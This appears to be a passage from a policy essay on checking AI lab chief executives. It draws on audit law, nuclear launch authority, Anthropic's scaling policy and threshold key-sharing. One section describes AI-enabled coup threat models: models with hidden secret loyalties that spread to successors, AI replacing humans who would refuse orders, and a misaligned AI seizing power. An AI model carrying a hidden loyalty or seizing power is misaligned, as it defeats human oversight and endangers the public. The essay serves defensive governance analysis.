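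Both standards acknowledge that these tests have limits. PCAOB warns that a properly performed audit can still miss a fraud, because people may forge documents and several people may tell the same false story. IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by employees. Auditors also look mainly at past events. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months, long enough to span at least one year-end.

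### Making executives answer for the controls

Auditors who suspect an executive need someone else to report to. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) therefore gives this role to an audit committee of the board. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it in other ways. The committee appoints the outside auditor, sets the auditor's pay and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. It can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

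The committee must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting, and the act prohibits retaliation against those who report fraud. Officers and directors may not mislead the auditor. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out.

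The same two executives must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report is not misleading, that they have evaluated the company's controls within the past 90 days, and that they have told the auditors and the committee about any fraud involving management, however small. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2024), an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The limits rise to 20 years and $5 million if the offence is wilful.

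These measures make discovery of an improper order more likely and give the executive who issues it more to lose, but they don't physically prevent it. Certification also makes it harder for the executive to claim ignorance later. The protection is weaker if the chief executive controls most of the shareholders' votes and can therefore replace the directors on the committee.

A lab could adopt a version of this with little effort. Every three months, the chief executive would sign a statement that the exemption register includes every exemption they requested, approved or know about. Internal audit would report any omissions to a board committee, and staff could write to the same committee anonymously. The chief executive might still lie, but asking an engineer for an unrecorded exemption becomes riskier when the engineer knows about the signed statement.

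### Why one person can order a nuclear launch

The president's control over nuclear weapons began as a restriction on the military. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, commanders planned to use a third bomb on 19 August 1945. When President Truman learned of this, he told them not to use another without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use atomic weapons. The president's sole authority still rests largely on policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

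The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that the US president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order the use of nuclear weapons. Senior officers can give advice, but must then transmit the order and carry it out. Everyone who handles the weapons has to pass the reliability programme and obey the two-person rule, but neither requirement applies to the president. The codes and procedures confirm that an order came from the president without checking whether the president is well, sober or right.

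Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, which provides some protection. But an unwise strike can be legal, and an officer with a few minutes to decide would probably assume that lawyers had already considered whether the order was legal.

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch for two reasons, speed and civilian control. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could reach Washington in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes, and one from Russia in about 30. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* traces the emphasis on speed and a single decision-maker to the fear of a sudden Soviet attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that sole authority was also meant partly to prevent rogue commanders from launching weapons themselves.

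In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had served in air rescue in Vietnam, was training to join a missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended discharging him for a lack of leadership qualities. The Air Force said a launch officer did not need to know the answer, but Hering said he did. He left the service in 1975.

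The Air Force's concern was reasonable. A lieutenant in an underground control centre cannot judge the president's state of mind, and if every crew tried, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. But Hering had found a real gap, and ending his career did not close it and may have taught other officers not to ask. Any check on the president's judgement should come from someone who can talk to the president.

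Proposals for a second approver mostly concern first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has launched one. *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, a paper on launch authority, discusses calls for Congress to approve first use. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2016 would have barred first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defence confirm that a launch order was genuine and the attorney general confirm that it was legal.

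The objection about speed is weak against these proposals, since a country that strikes first usually chooses when to do it. But because the proposals cover only first use, they would not apply to a president who reacts to a false warning of incoming missiles, since that president would believe the strike was retaliation. This is one of the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Another difficulty is that the president appoints the secretary of defence and the attorney general and can dismiss them, so a determined president might replace an official who refused. That would take time and attract attention, so the veto would still have some value. A veto held by Congress would be more independent, but allies might doubt American promises to defend them, and secrecy would be harder to keep. It is also legally unresolved whether Congress can limit the president's power in this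 way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

A lab's chief executive rarely has a comparable need for speed. Stopping a dangerous model can be urgent, but copying weights or turning off a log can almost always wait for a second person. The argument for civilian control applies more closely, because if the security team could lock out the chief executive and the board, a few engineers whom nobody had chosen for that role would gain power over the model.

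### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced a recommendation that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive. The recommendation remains in the July version. It calls for limits on the ability of all staff, including a company's "most privileged technical employees", to get around internal rules on using models. A company following it would have to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The argument would have to cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and unauthorised changes to the models.

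The recommendation that the industry restrict what executives can do applies only once AI can automate or greatly speed up research, which could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). Anthropic's plans for itself do not mention the chief executive. The closest item is a plan to log and search all critical AI development, which presumably covers executives too. Anthropic aims to move toward this by 1 January 2027, but describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. The plan is also only to detect what executives do, not to restrict it.

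If an alert about the chief executive goes to a security manager whom the chief executive can dismiss, that manager may be as powerless as Barings' auditors were. A lab should therefore send alerts about executives directly to a board committee.

Anthropic argues that competition prevents it from following the industry recommendations unilaterally. That argument is reasonable for security measures that slow research every day, but it is much weaker here, because requiring a chief executive to get a second person's approval before accessing the weights would take almost no research time.

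Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy need the board's approval, so the chief executive cannot rewrite it alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them, but the trust cannot veto them. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, including one that strengthened the trust's powers. Zvi argues that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the contents at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February version, says the company has always been able to revise its commitments.

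Executives can also waive a step without changing the policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal, retired in October 2026, to audit the alignment of powerful internal models. The Responsible Scaling Officer could, "and usually will", allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, if the company finished it and sought another approval within "a reasonable period". Some early use is unavoidable, and the company promised to examine these decisions in its risk reports. But the waiver had no fixed expiry date, and a 30-day limit would have been easy to check.

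Staff who object have some protection. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations and promises not to retaliate. It gives the board quarterly updates and commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy should also guarantee that a complaint about the chief executive reaches a director, as it already does for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

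### Whether a few people could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most serious argument for holding executives to the rules. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country using future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies would also be at risk.

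The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to administer the country and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. This dependence is a separation of duties on the scale of a country, though nobody designed it for that purpose. If AI can do all this work, a leader no longer needs those people to cooperate.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the paper, gives three ways in which this could happen.

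| Risk factor | How it could help a plotter |
|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to a leader | The leader replaces soldiers or officials who might refuse with AI systems that will not |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Someone with access to training builds in a hidden loyalty, and other organisations then use the model for sensitive work |
| Exclusive access | A few people use a model that is far stronger than anything their opponents have |

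A model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to successors it helps to train, in which case the plotter would need to tamper with only one model.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to have independent groups test whether they do. They also recommend that developers audit models and training data for secret loyalties, and make security strong enough to stop senior executives from obtaining a model without safeguards. They want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. They call on governments to require these measures, build expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch, and make sure no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

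One reply is that someone plotting a coup would need a large lead in AI. If several companies and governments have models of similar strength, a chief executive who attacks a government will face defenders with comparable AI. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is possible now. It is less reassuring about the future, because a lab whose AI speeds up its own research might gain that lead before outsiders notice, particularly if it keeps its best models internal.

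Another reply, from a commenter on an online version of *AI-enabled coups*, is that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then seize power for itself. This risk gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

The proposed controls also create risks. Giving more groups access to powerful models increases the number of people who might misuse or steal them. A lab can reduce this risk by letting outsiders use a model under supervision without giving them the weights. Government oversight is also risky because heads of state are among the likely plotters, and a law that lets a president direct a lab's models could make a coup easier.

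Nobody can confidently estimate the probability of such a coup. But a lab already needs most of the controls against it, such as two-party approval, protected logs and review of training code, to prevent theft and sabotage. Applying them to executives too takes little extra effort. The threat of punishment is a poor substitute for these controls, because someone planning to take over a government does not expect to face its courts.

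### Who could still remove each control

Four kinds of control could restrain a chief executive, and somebody can remove each of them.

| Control | Who could still remove it |
|---|---|
| Second approver outside the chief executive's reporting line | The board, if only the board can dismiss the approver; otherwise the chief executive |
| Veto by the board or a trust | Owners with enough votes; staff and investors who threaten to leave |
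| Notice to the government | The legislature, if a law requires it; the company, if notice is voluntary |
| Technical lock | Enough key holders acting together; whoever maintains the machines |

A second approver's independence depends on their job security. In the earlier calculation for weapons custodians, one failure in ten had a cause that made both people fail, and the yearly chance of a joint failure was about 1 in 10,000. If the chief executive hires the approver, sets their bonus and can dismiss them, that share might be eight in ten, which would raise the yearly chance to about 1 in 1,250. A fixed term and a salary set by the board would help. Automatically reporting every refusal to the board would also help, because an executive may otherwise keep asking different people until one agrees.

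A board has more formal power, but may not be able to use it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out depended on the support of people who had no vote on the decision.

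Staff will not always side with the chief executive, and threatening to leave is one of the few ways they can restrain one. That threat weakens as AI does more of a lab's work, because a chief executive whose AI agents can keep the company running may not need to bring back staff who leave. This applies Davidson and colleagues' argument to a single company.

A trust can be more independent than a board because its members do not own shares. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change its trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some override like this is necessary in case the trustees behave badly. It would be safer if any reduction in a trust's or board's powers took effect only after 60 days' public notice, so that an executive could not remove a veto and, on the same day, do what it would have blocked.

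Notifying the government does not directly block a waiver, so the notice has to arrive early. A lab could have software send a notice before any waiver of a control on weights or training takes effect. If an executive has to write the notice, a dishonest one will not send it. The notice should go to a legislative committee as well as a government agency, since the head of the government might be involved in the wrongdoing. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a worrying notice among many routine ones.

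A technical lock can stop an executive whom everyone else is afraid to refuse. The lab splits a digital key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. One method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. The computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, gives each person one point on it, and then deletes the parabola and the key. Any three people can redraw the curve and read off the key, but two people learn nothing about it because parabolas through their two points can cross the axis at any height.

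Who holds the shares matters a great deal. Suppose each person other than the chief executive has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the chief executive can force the lock open | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and one approver, both needed | 20% | 19% |
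| Any three of five, including the chief executive | 18% | 0.9% |
| Any three of five, with no share for the chief executive | 6% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five, with no share for the chief executive | 0.7% | 8% |

If the chief executive is one of the five holders, the arrangement is hardly better than having one approver, because the chief executive needs only two of the other four to agree. Taking away the chief executive's share cuts the risk by two-thirds without making the lock any harder to open for a good reason. These figures are invented, and they are far too optimistic if all five holders work for the chief executive, since one threat could then sway them all. The lab should therefore choose some holders from outside the company.

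A computer has to unlock the stored weights to run the model, so locking them is not enough protection. The lab should also configure its machines to run only programs that three holders have approved. An engineer who receives an improper order could still write a program to copy the weights, but the machines would not run it without that approval. Ordinary updates would need some delegated approval, because signing every one would take too much of the holders' time.

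Anthropic has built part of what such a system needs. It has a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal model output, which has already exposed one harmless fault. These checks could reveal that an executive had secretly swapped in another model, if the alarm reached someone the executive did not control. They would not reveal a secret loyalty already in the approved weights.

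Engineers who maintain the machines could still replace the hardware that enforces the lock, so the lab should require two people for that work and have an outsider inspect it. The chief executive could also order staff to train a new model on machines without a lock. That would take a lot of computing power and probably months of work, which would give directors, employees and regulators a chance to find out and object.
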